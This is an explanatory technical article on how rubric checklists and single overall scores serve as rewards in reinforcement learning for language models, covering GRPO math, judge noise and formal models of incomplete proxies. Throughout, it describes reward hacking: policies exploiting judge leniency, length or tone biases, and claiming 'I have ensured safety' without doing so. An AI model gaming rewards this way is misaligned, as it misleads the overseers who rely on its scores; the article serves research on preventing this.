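# Scoring AI outputs by fixed yes/no criteria or by one overall score: effects on preference learning and reward hacking

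## How an answer becomes a reward: one overall score or a list of yes/no checks

A language model is a neural network that first learns to predict the next fragment of text in a very large collection of documents. After this stage, called pretraining, the model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. A large part of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to prompts, each answer receives a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the highly rewarded ones more likely. The model being trained is usually called the policy because the algorithm treats it as a rule for producing answers.

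A program can check the answer to an arithmetic problem against the known result. No program can do that for medical advice or a cover letter, so a person or, more often, another language model has to judge the answer. The judge can give the whole answer one overall score, or answer a list of yes/no questions, one for each criterion, and a formula then turns the verdicts into a reward. Such a list, with a weight for each criterion, is a rubric. In both designs, training pushes the policy for hundreds or thousands of steps toward whatever raises the reward. The designs differ in how steady the reward is, what it leaves out, and how a policy can raise it without writing better answers.

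### Scores learned from comparisons

The older route to a reward starts with pairs. People read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. In the standard recipe, as Lambert (2025) describes it in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers collect many such choices, fit a reward model to them, and then train the policy on the reward model's scores. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number r(x, y) for a prompt x and an answer y. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of pairwise choice, connects these numbers to the choices people made:

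$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If the two scores are equal, the model gives each answer a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point gives the first answer a 73% chance, and a lead of three points gives it 95%. Fitting means minimising −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)) over the data, where y_c is the answer people chose and y_r the one they rejected. The loss is large when the reward model scores the rejected answer higher.

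This formula depends only on the differences between scores. Adding five points to every score changes no prediction, so a score of 2.3 means nothing without another score to compare it with. The pairs also don't record why a rater preferred an answer. The rater may have chosen it because it was correct or because it was longer, and the reward model fits whatever features correlate with the choices. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a reason for moving to explicit criteria, because reward models built on preferences tend to pick up on length, formatting quirks and annotators' biases.

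Developers can also skip the fitting and prompt a capable general-purpose model to act as judge, partly because it is cheaper. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs about a dollar or more, and one from a frontier model less than a cent. As a rule of thumb, Lambert says human data is noisy but has little bias, while a model's judgements have little noise but a strong bias. Bias is the more awkward problem for reinforcement learning, because a policy can learn to exploit a mistake that a judge makes every time.

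### From scores to updates

Most of the work on rubric rewards trains the policy with Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning in open models, introduced. For each prompt the policy writes a group of G answers: 64 in that paper, 16 in the experiments of Gunjal and colleagues. Each answer gets a reward r_i, and the algorithm converts the rewards into advantages:

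$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The algorithm raises the probability of every token (word fragment) in an answer that scores above the group's average (a positive advantage) and lowers it for an answer that scores below (a negative advantage). A separate penalty keeps the policy from drifting too far from a reference copy of itself. In the basic version, every token in an answer has the same advantage, so even an excellent paragraph becomes less likely if it is part of a below-average answer.

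GRPO therefore rewards each answer relative to the others in its group. If a judge scores every answer two points too high, the advantages don't change, because the mean rises by two points as well. If all the answers to a prompt get the same reward, every r_i equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Because the formula divides by the spread, small gaps can weigh as much as large ones. For example, a group split evenly between rewards of 0.74 and 0.76 produces the same advantages as one split evenly between 0.2 and 0.8. The update is the same whether the 0.02 gap reflects a difference in quality or noise in the judge's scores.

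### Two ways to arrive at the number

Gunjal and colleagues use the simplest version of the overall score as a baseline. The judge reads the prompt and the answer and gives a mark from 1 to 10, which the training code rescales to between 0 and 1. A learned reward model also gives a single score, but on an open-ended scale.

Under a rubric with K criteria, the judge returns a verdict s_k for each one, 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it does not. With w_k as the weight of criterion k, the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

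$$R = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k s_k}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k}$$

*Rubrics as Rewards* and *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) both use this formula. Dividing by the total weight puts a prompt with seven criteria on the same scale as one with twenty. Yang and colleagues prove that the division makes no difference under GRPO, because all answers to a prompt share the same divisor and the advantage formula cancels it. To handle faults, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) allows negative weights for undesirable properties and credits the answer with the absolute value of the weight when the property is absent. *Rubrics as Rewards* gets the same effect by wording the criterion positively, as in "avoids misinformation", so that meeting it earns points. Both methods add up the points, so credit on one criterion can make up for failure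 on another.

The yes/no verdicts are combined into R, one number per answer, and the optimiser receives only that number, as it would from a judge with a ten-point scale. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) states that there is no separate gradient for each criterion and that the structure lies in the measurement that precedes the reward. A single update reflects how an answer scored relative to the others in its group, but not which criteria it failed. A criterion affects learning statistically, over many groups, because meeting it raises an answer's score by the criterion's share of the weight. A variant called *GDPO* (2026) normalises each component of the reward within the group before adding them up. This preserves some distinctions that a plain sum erases, but still produces one advantage per answer.

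In a hybrid method that Gunjal and colleagues call implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric, including the weights, and combines the criteria itself into a single score from 1 to 10. An experiment that compares "rubric" with "no rubric" may therefore be changing both the judge's instructions and the rule that produces the score.

### A headache after a fall

In an invented example, a user writes that they fell yesterday, hit their head, and now have a headache. The rubric for this prompt has four equally weighted criteria: the answer names the warning signs that need emergency care, advises rest, names a suitable painkiller, and states nothing false. The policy writes four answers.

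| Answer | Warning signs | Rest | Painkiller | Nothing false | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | +1.41 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | −1.41 |

Answer A leaves out the painkiller, while Answer B leaves out the signs of a possible brain injury, such as repeated vomiting or growing confusion. A reader who relied on Answer B might stay at home when they should be in hospital. Both answers earn 0.75, so the update treats them alike. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) criticise summing points in general because different patterns of verdicts can receive the same reward. Normalising each criterion separately, as *GDPO* does, would not break the tie here, because each of these two criteria is met by two of the four answers, so they count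 equally.

The list is still useful, because anyone who inspects the verdicts can see what is wrong with B and why C beats both A and B. A judge giving an overall score might well have scored B far below A, since it need not give a painkiller and a brain bleed equal weight. But it might also have preferred B for its reassuring tone, and the score alone would not show which had happened.

### Where the checklist came from

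*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the rubrics used in machine learning to educational measurement. It distinguishes holistic rubrics, which yield one overall judgement, from analytic rubrics, which score several dimensions separately, and atomic rubrics, which reduce each criterion to a yes/no proposition. In 2022, Anthropic's Constitutional AI brought written principles into training. A model used a principle drawn from a list to pick the better of two answers, and its choices replaced human preference pairs, but a reward model still supplied the score. Rule-based rewards for safety training followed in 2024 and fed verdicts on written rules into the reward itself. Lambert dates the growth of prompt-specific rubrics to late 2024 and 2025, when developers wanted to extend the success of reinforcement learning on checkable problems to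 prompts with no checkable answer. These rubrics take a lot of work to write by hand. For HealthBench, a 2025 medical test set, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations. For training data, developers mostly have a language model write the criteria.

### What "fixed" can mean

Writers on rubrics use "fixed" for three separate properties, and a rubric can have any of them without the others.

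"Fixed" may mean that the criteria are the same for every prompt. "Uses clear language" is a generic criterion of this kind. So are the principles of a constitution, which *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) classes as global and independent of the input. "Names the warning signs that need emergency care" is prompt-specific, because it would make no sense for a question about tax. The distinction is less clear in practice, because a model that writes thousands of rubrics reuses phrases. Yang and colleagues find stock phrases such as "well-organized" recurring across prompts in rubrics that are supposed to be specific.

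"Fixed" may also mean that the criteria are frozen, meaning they stay unchanged throughout training. Prompt-specific criteria are very often frozen. The headache question has its own list, but that list is the same on the fiftieth pass as on the first, even though the policy may by then be writing quite different answers. A reward model is also frozen if it is fitted before training starts and left unchanged. *DeepSeekMath* warned that an old reward model may no longer suffice as the policy changes, and experimented with retraining it on fresh answers during training.

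The third sense concerns the weights. Gunjal and colleagues set these by hand, giving essential criteria 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.8. If the warning signs count as essential, rest as important, the painkiller as optional and the absence of falsehood as a pitfall, answer A earns 0.89 and answer B still earns 0.64, so they no longer tie. But these weights don't adjust as training progresses. Yazdani and colleagues point out that fixed weights express how much a criterion should count, not how well it distinguishes the current answers. All four answers in the table advise rest, so that criterion adds 0.25 to every reward and contributes nothing to any advantage. This condition, in which nearly all answers get the same verdict on a criterion, is called saturation.

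The same formula can be used whether the judge assesses the criteria separately or together. In the explicit version of *Rubrics as Rewards*, the judge assesses each criterion independently, while in *Rubric Dropout* a single call returns all the verdicts. With sixteen answers and ten criteria, one request per criterion means 160 requests for each prompt, compared with sixteen if each answer gets a single call. But verdicts from the same call may influence one another. A judge that has just noted the missing warning signs in B may be quicker to find a falsehood there too, and a fluent answer may get the benefit of the doubt on every criterion. If the errors all move together, ten verdicts carry little more information than one. The argument that a list is the steadier measure therefore depends on errors being at least partly independent, as *Rubric-Grounded RL* acknowledges.

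### Reward hacking and the hacking surface

Whatever its form, the reward is a proxy, a stand-in for the quality that people want. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal account of when a proxy can mislead. Write J(π) for the total reward that a policy π can expect. A proxy is hackable with respect to the true reward if there are two policies π and π′ such that

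$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

In words, some change of behaviour looks like progress on the proxy and is a step backwards in fact.

Their example is a cleaning robot whose reward works like a rubric with three criteria. The robot either cleans or does not clean the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen, and each clean room adds its weight to the reward. If all three rooms matter equally but the proxy rewards only the attic, it wrongly ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. Wrong weights can also reverse a ranking, even when the proxy counts every room. If the rooms are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 3 but the proxy weights them equally, it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5, above cleaning the kitchen alone, worth 3. If the true values are 1, 1.5 and 2, the same equal weights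 are harmless. Whether crude weights are safe therefore depends on true values that the designer may not know.

The headache rubric fails this test under ordinary assumptions. Suppose naming the warning signs is really worth five times as much as meeting any other criterion. An answer that names them, states nothing false and stops there scores 0.5 on the rubric but is worth 6 points out of 8. Answer B, which omits them, scores 0.75 but is worth only 3 points. A policy that moves from the first kind of answer to the second gets a higher reward but becomes more dangerous.

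This definition is strict. Skalse and colleagues prove that once all randomised policies are allowed, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. Practically every usable reward is hackable in this sense, so calling a reward hackable does little to predict the result of a given training run. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition closer to practice, which counts training as hacking when the trained policy earns less true reward than a base policy. Experiments on language models mostly define reward hacking more loosely, as a rise in the proxy reward while the intended quality stalls or falls. This looser definition is the useful one for comparing the two designs. The intended quality can't be observed directly, so experimenters usually estimate it with a reference judge, a stronger model that scores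 answers for evaluation and never supplies the training reward.

The hacking surface of a reward is the set of ways a policy can gain proxy reward without gaining quality. For rubrics, Mahmoud and colleagues distinguish the judge's errors on sound criteria from the rubric's omissions. For example, a lenient judge may accept "See a doctor if you feel worse" as naming a warning sign, though it names none. As for omissions, none of the four criteria covers whether the user takes blood thinners, which make a blow to the head far more serious, and none penalises a three-page answer. Additive aggregation adds to the hacking surface because an answer can make up for failing a vital criterion by meeting an easy one, as answer B does.

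A judge giving an overall score isn't limited to listed criteria, so a good one can take the blood thinners into account without an instruction to do so. The same freedom lets the judge respond to length, confident phrasing or neat formatting. Some tricks may work on either design. Shan and Shao describe policies that repeat the language of the criteria, claiming "I have ensured safety" when they have done nothing to ensure it. That claim could mislead a judge using a ten-point scale as easily as one using a checklist.

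## Mathematical analysis of the training signal: noise, resolution and lost information

The main mathematical argument for a checklist is that when a judge makes ten separate decisions about an answer, its mistakes may partly cancel out. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) give this argument in its simplest form in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*.

### Averaging out the judge's errors

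Suppose criterion j deserves a score z_j between 0 and 1, and the judge reports z_j + ξ_j, where ξ_j is a random error. The derivation assumes that the errors average zero, have the same variance τ², and are independent of one another. The reward is a weighted average of the scores, so its error is the same weighted average of the ξ_j. With W as the total weight, the variance of that error is

$$\mathrm{Var} = \tau^2 \left[\left(\frac{w_1}{W}\right)^2 + \dots + \left(\frac{w_M}{W}\right)^2\right]$$

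This equals τ²/M_eff, where M_eff = W²/(w₁² + … + w_M²) is the effective number of criteria. If all M criteria have equal weight, M_eff equals M, so ten criteria cut the error variance to a tenth and the typical error to about a third. Unequal weights reduce the benefit. With the hand-set weights of Gunjal and colleagues (1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.8), M_eff is 3.5 for the four criteria of the headache rubric. Even criteria with equal weights can affect the reward unequally if the judge returns graded scores. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) shows that the gap between the judge's scores for meeting and missing a criterion then varies across criteria.

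Bhattarai and colleagues call the derivation a heuristic, not a guarantee of reliability, and their experiment doesn't test it. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on questions generated from about 100,000 scientific and technical documents. Each question had five to ten weighted criteria, and the judge, but not the policy, could see the source passage. On held-out questions, the policy's share of the rubric points rose from 26.1% to 71.7%, while a version fine-tuned on example answers reached 41.8%. But they trained no policy on an overall score from the same judge, so the experiment doesn't show that splitting the score into criteria produced the gain. They report only one run, and the judge that supplied the training reward also scored the held-out answers.

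### Errors that the criteria share

The assumption of independence does most of the work. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, derive the variance of a sum of errors when every pair has the same correlation. Dividing by M² turns their sum into an average of M equally weighted criteria. If the errors correlate at r, the variance is

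$$\tau^2\,\frac{1+(M-1)\,r}{M}$$

| Criteria | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20 τ² | 0.36 τ² | 0.60 τ² |
| 10 | 0.10 τ² | 0.28 τ² | 0.55 τ² |
| 50 | 0.02 τ² | 0.22 τ² | 0.51 τ² |

The variance never falls below rτ², however many criteria there are. At a correlation of 0.5, going from ten criteria to fifty takes five times as much judging and removes almost no noise.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) gives some idea of plausible error correlations. It compared ten language-model judges on a test set of preference pairs and found an average correlation of 0.21, which makes the ten judges worth about 3.5 independent ones. One judge's errors on different criteria for the same answer could easily be more correlated than different judges' errors, especially if the judge gives all its verdicts in one call, as Bhattarai and colleagues' judge does.

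A bias shared by all criteria is the extreme case, because averaging can't remove an error that always has the same direction. Under GRPO, this bias is harmless if it raises every answer's score equally, but not if the increase depends on the answer. Suppose a confident tone makes the judge ten percentage points more likely to pass any unmet criterion. An answer that meets none of the criteria then gains 0.10 in expected reward by sounding confident, whether the rubric has one criterion or fifty.

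Most of a judge's error seems to recur. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a judge marked the same ten answers ten times, and its verdicts on individual criteria were 98.3% consistent. Agreement with human experts is much lower. Mahmoud and colleagues report macro-F1 scores between about 75 and 81 for five judges, where 100 is perfect. Asking the same judge again won't expose recurring errors, though they can cancel within a rubric if the judge is too strict on one criterion and too lenient on another. Adding judges doesn't always help. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), Liu, Harrington and colleagues trained a small model on rubric rewards from several judges and found that a plain average of the judges' scores did no better than the best single judge.

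Adding criteria also helps only if each one favors the better answer on average. Shen and colleagues explicitly assume this in their analysis, and their experiments show that judgments can become less accurate when the assumption fails. GPT-4o picked the better of two answers 55.6% of the time without a rubric, but 42.9% of the time with criteria that a model had written from the prompt alone.

### Is one criterion easier to judge than a whole answer?

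The formula compares an average of M criteria with a single criterion. Concluding that a checklist beats an overall score requires assuming that the judge's error on a single criterion is no larger than its error on the whole answer. This is plausible for a criterion like "names a suitable painkiller", which a judge can look up in the text, but less so for "shows appropriate empathy".

Yes/no verdicts are also coarse, so each mistake is large. A verdict that is wrong 10% of the time has an error variance of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. If a judge using a ten-point scale is typically off by one point, its error variance on the same scale is about 0.012. With these illustrative figures, it takes an average of eight criteria with independent errors to match the overall score. If the errors correlate at 0.5, the variance of the average never falls below 0.045, so no number of criteria is enough.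 Large enough errors in the overall score would reverse this result, so the comparison depends on the error rates measured in practice.

### The signal shrinks along with the noise

Under GRPO, the absolute size of the noise matters less than its size relative to the real differences between answers, and averaging reduces those differences as well as the noise. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) prove that when the scores for different groups of criteria have equal variance and are not perfectly correlated, their weighted sum has a lower variance than any one of them. The proof uses the same algebra as the noise formula, with the correlation between scores in place of the correlation between errors. On HealthBench, with sixteen answers per prompt, they measured a variance of 0.10 for the full rubric and between 0.16 and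 0.20 for single groups of criteria such as accuracy or completeness.

Lan and colleagues conclude that summing weakens the learning signal. Under GRPO that doesn't follow from the shrinkage alone, because halving every reward leaves the advantages unchanged. It follows if the noise shrinks less than the signal. For M equal criteria whose true scores correlate at ρ and whose errors correlate at r, the ratio of signal variance to noise variance changes, relative to a single criterion, by the factor

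$$\frac{1+(M-1)\,\rho}{1+(M-1)\,r}$$

Averaging therefore helps only when the correct verdicts on different criteria correlate more strongly than the judge's errors do. Yazdani and colleagues found average correlations between pairs of verdicts of only 0.04 to 0.12 in four datasets. With ρ at 0.1, averaging ten criteria with independent errors improves the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of 1.9, far short of ten. If the errors correlate at 0.2, averaging makes the ratio worse.

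Dividing by the spread of the rewards is itself a problem when the spread is small. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a lower limit on the noise in GRPO's updates that is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards.

A long rubric can therefore hide a real difference. If two answers differ on one criterion out of ten, the gap between their total scores is a tenth of what it would be if the judge checked that criterion alone, while the typical error falls only to about a third, even if the errors are fully independent. Saturated criteria make this worse because they add occasional misjudgements but no information. Yazdani and colleagues found that between 52% and 81% of criteria, depending on the dataset and policy, got the same verdict for every answer in a group. An overall score does not inherently dilute differences this way, because a judge can give one answer a 3 and another a 9 over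 a single decisive fault.

### How many grades a checklist can give

Bhattarai and colleagues also argue that rubrics give a higher-resolution signal. A pass/fail check on the whole answer has two possible results, while ten yes/no criteria can produce 2¹⁰, or 1,024, patterns of verdicts. Because a rubric awards partial credit, the policy can learn from the difference between a bad answer and a slightly better one, which is useful early in training, when almost no answer is fully correct.

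With equal weights, however, those patterns produce only eleven distinct rewards, from zero criteria met to ten, which is one more than a ten-point scale offers. The reward of 0.5 alone covers 252 patterns. Unequal weights give some of these patterns different rewards, but only as finely as the weights differ. Scoring by criteria therefore offers a real gain in resolution over a single pass/fail check, but only a slight one over an overall score.

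Scoring each criterion on a continuous scale can still lose information. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris et al., 2026), a paper on image captions, proves that when GRPO adds up several continuous rewards before normalising, it treats all answers with the same total alike. A caption that is accurate but incomplete can therefore tie with one that is complete but partly invented.

### Normalising each reward separately

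*GDPO* shows that normalisation discards still more information. When two answers are each scored with two yes/no rewards, each answer's total is 0, 1 or 2. The advantages are −0.71 and 0.71 whether the totals are 0 and 1, 1 and 2, or 0 and 2. (The paper computes the standard deviation with n − 1; with n, the advantages would be −1 and 1.) An answer that scores higher than the other on both rewards therefore gets no more reinforcement than if it scored higher on only one and tied on the other.

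Normalising each reward separately restores the difference. Before a final rescaling across the training batch, an answer that scores higher on both rewards has an advantage of 1.41, and one that scores higher on only one has 0.71.

Separate normalisation recovers less than it may seem to, because it gives zero advantages whenever all the answers have equal totals on two yes/no rewards. In that case, any difference between answers on one reward is matched by an opposite difference on the other, so the normalised values cancel exactly. *GDPO* also describes three answers that all total 1, where the first two earn one reward and the third earns the other, and incorrectly states that their advantages are non-zero.

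In training, the method did somewhat better than ordinary GRPO. In one test, small models learned to call external software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct format. Over five runs, the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 32.8% accuracy with separate normalisation and 30.2% without, and 80.7% of its outputs were correctly formatted, compared with 76.3%. A 3-billion-parameter model gained 1.7 percentage points in accuracy and 0.6 in correct formatting. GRPO without the division by the spread, which in theory also separates more combinations, produced no correctly formatted outputs.

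A second test rewarded models for solving mathematics problems and for staying under 4,000 tokens. On AIME, a set of competition problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 29.4% with separate normalisation and 23.1% with ordinary GRPO. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 53.1% and 50.2% respectively. Even with separate normalisation, both models were slightly less accurate than before training, when most of their answers ran over the limit. On two of the five test sets, the larger model did marginally better with ordinary GRPO.

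These experiments used two or three rewards at a time, computed by programs. They show what happens to information when rewards are added up, but provide little evidence about ten criteria scored by a fallible judge. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from training runs, reports that none of four variants of separate normalisation beat a baseline that made other rewards depend on correctness. The evidence is weak, since one variant crashed or became unstable and another ran out of memory, but the plain version with five rewards also failed.

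### Easy rewards and rare passes

The mathematics runs also show that changing a reward's weight may have little effect, because the policy responds to how easily it can earn the reward as well as to how much the reward is worth. Staying under the length limit is easier than solving the problem, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while its correctness at first fell. *GDPO* then reduced the weight on length for the 7-billion-parameter model. At 0.75 and 0.5 of the original weight, the share of overlong answers hardly changed. The models clearly started to write longer answers only at 0.25.

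Making the easy reward conditional on the hard one worked better. When only correct answers could earn the length reward, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7% under separate normalisation, above its 55.4% before training, but the share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. The headache rubric could likewise give credit for rest and a painkiller only if the answer names the warning signs. Answer B would then drop from 0.75 to 0.25 and no longer tie with A. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) keeps the criteria unchanged and tests conjunctive aggregation, which applies the same idea to whole groups of criteria.

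Separate normalisation has a cost of its own when few answers meet a criterion. If a share p of the group passes, each pass receives a normalised value of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

When scores on a yes/no criterion are standardized within a group of answers, a passing answer gets a score of 1 if half the group passes. If only one answer in a group of sixteen passes, it gets √15, about 3.9, and the other fifteen get −0.26 each. The larger score is useful if the one pass is a real success on a hard criterion. If the judge passed that answer by mistake, the error has nearly four times the weight of a correct verdict on an evenly split criterion.

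Isolated grading errors need not be rare. When Yazdani and colleagues obtained three verdicts on each item, 1.27% of individual verdicts differed from the majority. If false passes occur independently at that rate, a criterion that no answer meets will still have at least one pass in nearly a fifth of groups of sixteen answers. A plain sum of ten criteria limits the effect of one false pass to 0.1 of a point of reward, but GRPO can still magnify that difference when the other answers in the group are tied.

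### Weighing a verdict by what it reveals

Rubric Response Theory, the method of Yazdani and colleagues, replaces the sum. It borrows from item response theory, which psychologists developed for scoring exams. Each answer has a hidden quality z. Each criterion has a difficulty b, the quality at which an answer has an even chance of passing, and a discrimination a, which measures how sharply the chance of passing rises around that point:

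$$P(\text{pass}) = \Phi\big(a\,(z-b)\big)$$

Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shape. A small neural network predicts a and b from the prompt and the wording of the criterion, and training updates the network on new verdicts as the policy changes. The method then estimates each answer's quality as the value that best explains all its verdicts together, under the prior assumption that quality follows a bell curve. This estimate is the reward.

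Suppose a rubric has two criteria, each with a discrimination of 1, and their difficulties are 0 and 2. An answer that meets only the easier criterion gets an estimated quality of 0.43, while one that meets only the harder criterion gets 0.62. An equally weighted sum would give both answers 0.5.

The main theorem concerns how well a reward can detect small differences in quality, measured as the squared rate at which the expected reward changes with quality, divided by the reward's variance. The best weight for a criterion depends on its difficulty, its discrimination and the quality of the answer. If two criteria differ in difficulty or discrimination, no fixed set of weights is best at every quality level. *Focal Reward* (2026) similarly shows, by a different argument, that fixed weights point training in a suboptimal direction when some criteria have more room for improvement than others.

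The theorem depends on the shape of the curve. With a logistic curve, which has a very similar S-shape and is also standard in exam scoring, fixed weights proportional to discrimination are best at every quality level. The data barely favour the normal curve, which scores 87.1 against the logistic's 86.3 on a measure of how well the model ranks passes above failures. Under either curve, though, weights that a developer sets by importance alone will generally not be the most informative.

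In this model, a rare result moves the estimate more than a common one, regardless of how important the criterion is. When an answer has a 10% chance of meeting a criterion, a pass moves the estimate nine times as strongly as a failure would. At a 90% chance, a failure moves it nine times as strongly as a pass. An answer that omits the warning signs of a brain injury is therefore penalized heavily if almost every other answer names them, but only slightly if almost none does, even though the omission is equally dangerous to the reader in both cases.

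The model also assumes that a single shared quality makes a better answer more likely to pass every criterion. A rubric that asks for both thoroughness and brevity may violate this assumption. Yazdani and colleagues found that the fitted quality explains 73% to 85% of the statistical dependence between pairs of verdicts, with the rest concentrated among similarly worded criteria. But it predicts individual verdicts only weakly. When they hid an answer's verdict on one criterion and predicted it from the others, they ranked passing answers above failing ones 65.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A plain average of the other verdicts did equally well.

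Averaged over four datasets, the Qwen3.5-4B policy trained with the new method met 1.7 percentage points more criteria than the one trained on the weighted sum. For two other policies, the differences were −0.2 and +0.1 points. Each condition had a single training run, so differences this small could be due to chance, and the measure doesn't capture any quality that the rubric omits. The new method produced shorter answers in all twelve combinations of policy and dataset.

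In tests with artificial errors, whether Rubric Response Theory handled noise better than a plain count of criteria met depended on the kind of error. The tests flipped verdicts and compared the resulting advantages with those from clean verdicts. When the errors fell on a random-looking 30% of the criteria, Rubric Response Theory stayed closer to the clean advantages in all nineteen settings, because it could learn to discount the unreliable criteria. When the judge was instead lenient towards longer answers, the plain count stayed closer in all nineteen.

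## Theoretical models of what an incomplete fixed list encourages

A policy can earn a high reward for poor answers when the rubric leaves out something readers care about, even if the judge never makes a mistake. The headache rubric, for example, leaves out blood thinners and the length of the answer. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) analyses what happens when an optimiser pursues such a partial list for a long time. The paper is about AI systems in general, but a rubric with fixed criteria closely fits its definition of an incomplete objective.

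### Named and unnamed attributes

In their model, a state of the world is a list of L numbers, s = (s₁, …, s_L), one for each attribute people value. True utility U(s) rises whenever any attribute rises. Resources are limited, so a state is feasible only if c(s) ≤ 0, where c also rises with every attribute. Each attribute i has a minimum value b_i. The designer gives the optimiser a proxy utility that rises with each of J attributes, where J < L, and does not depend on the others. The optimiser then changes the state gradually until the proxy approaches its highest feasible value. For a rubric, the state would be the qualities of the policy's typical answers, and the J attributes would be the qualities the criteria check.

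Theorem 1 states that if this process converges, every unnamed attribute ends at its floor. The proof is short. Suppose the process settles at a state s* in which some unnamed attribute k is still above its floor. Lowering k by a small amount ε leaves the proxy unchanged, because the proxy doesn't depend on k, but it reduces the cost. The saving pays for a small increase δ in some named attribute j. With e_k and e_j standing for one unit of each attribute, the new state

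$$s' = s^* - \varepsilon\, e_k + \delta\, e_j$$

is feasible and has a higher proxy value. So s* was not the optimum after all. The optimiser needs no aversion to the unnamed attributes. They fall because whatever they use up could raise a named attribute instead.

### A case with four attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), the diversity of the content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). True utility is A + B + C + D, and the sum of the four squares cannot exceed 100. Well-being is very hard to measure and diversity is costly to measure, so the proxy is A + B.

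This example sets the floors at zero and starts at A = B = 2 and C = D = 6.78, which uses the whole budget. The values below are for the path that keeps A equal to B and C equal to D.

| A and B, each | C and D, each | Proxy (A + B) | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.78 | 4 | 17.6 |
| 3 | 6.40 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 6.78 | 2 | 13.6 | 17.6 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
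| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, true utility rises with the proxy, because A and B are scarce and raising them requires little sacrifice. True utility peaks at 20, the highest value any feasible state can reach. It then falls, but drops below its starting level only after the proxy has made about 94% of its total gain. Over the proxy's last 0.6 points, true utility falls by 3.4 points. A developer who compared the policy with its starting point at almost any moment before that would have seen an improvement.

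The result also depends on which attributes the proxy includes. If the proxy were C + D, true utility would fall from the first step, because C and D are already plentiful and increasing them further would mean reducing A and B.

### When optimisation must end badly

Theorem 2 gives a condition for the final state to be worse than the first one, which Theorem 1 doesn't establish. For every utility level u, the states that satisfy the cost constraint and have utility of at least u must form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Loosely, a large enough change in any direction either violates the cost constraint or lowers utility below u. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this condition holds exactly when any incomplete proxy can do unlimited harm, meaning that for any u, true utility ends at or below u if the floor of an unnamed attribute is low enough.

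That is a large proviso. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth points out that a floor may stop the decline while people are still better off than at the start. In one of his examples, two attributes both begin at 2, for a utility of 4, and maximising only one of them raises utility to about 4.25. Neth also objects that compactness rules out every utility function with a worst possible value. This objection applies directly to language models, since any ordinary scale of answer quality has a lowest value.

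Neth instead proposes a condition called Actual Balance. It requires that some attribute missing from the list starts above its floor, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the starting state. If the condition holds, Theorem 1 implies that optimisation eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing. The four-attribute case meets it narrowly, because with C at zero the other three attributes can give a total utility of at most 17.3, compared with 17.6 at the start. The condition seems easy to meet for a rubric that doesn't mention clarity, because an answer that no reader can follow is worse than an ordinary one however many criteria it satisfies.

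These results describe where optimisation ends but not how many steps it takes, and a real training run may stop long before the decline begins.

### A complete list with the wrong weights

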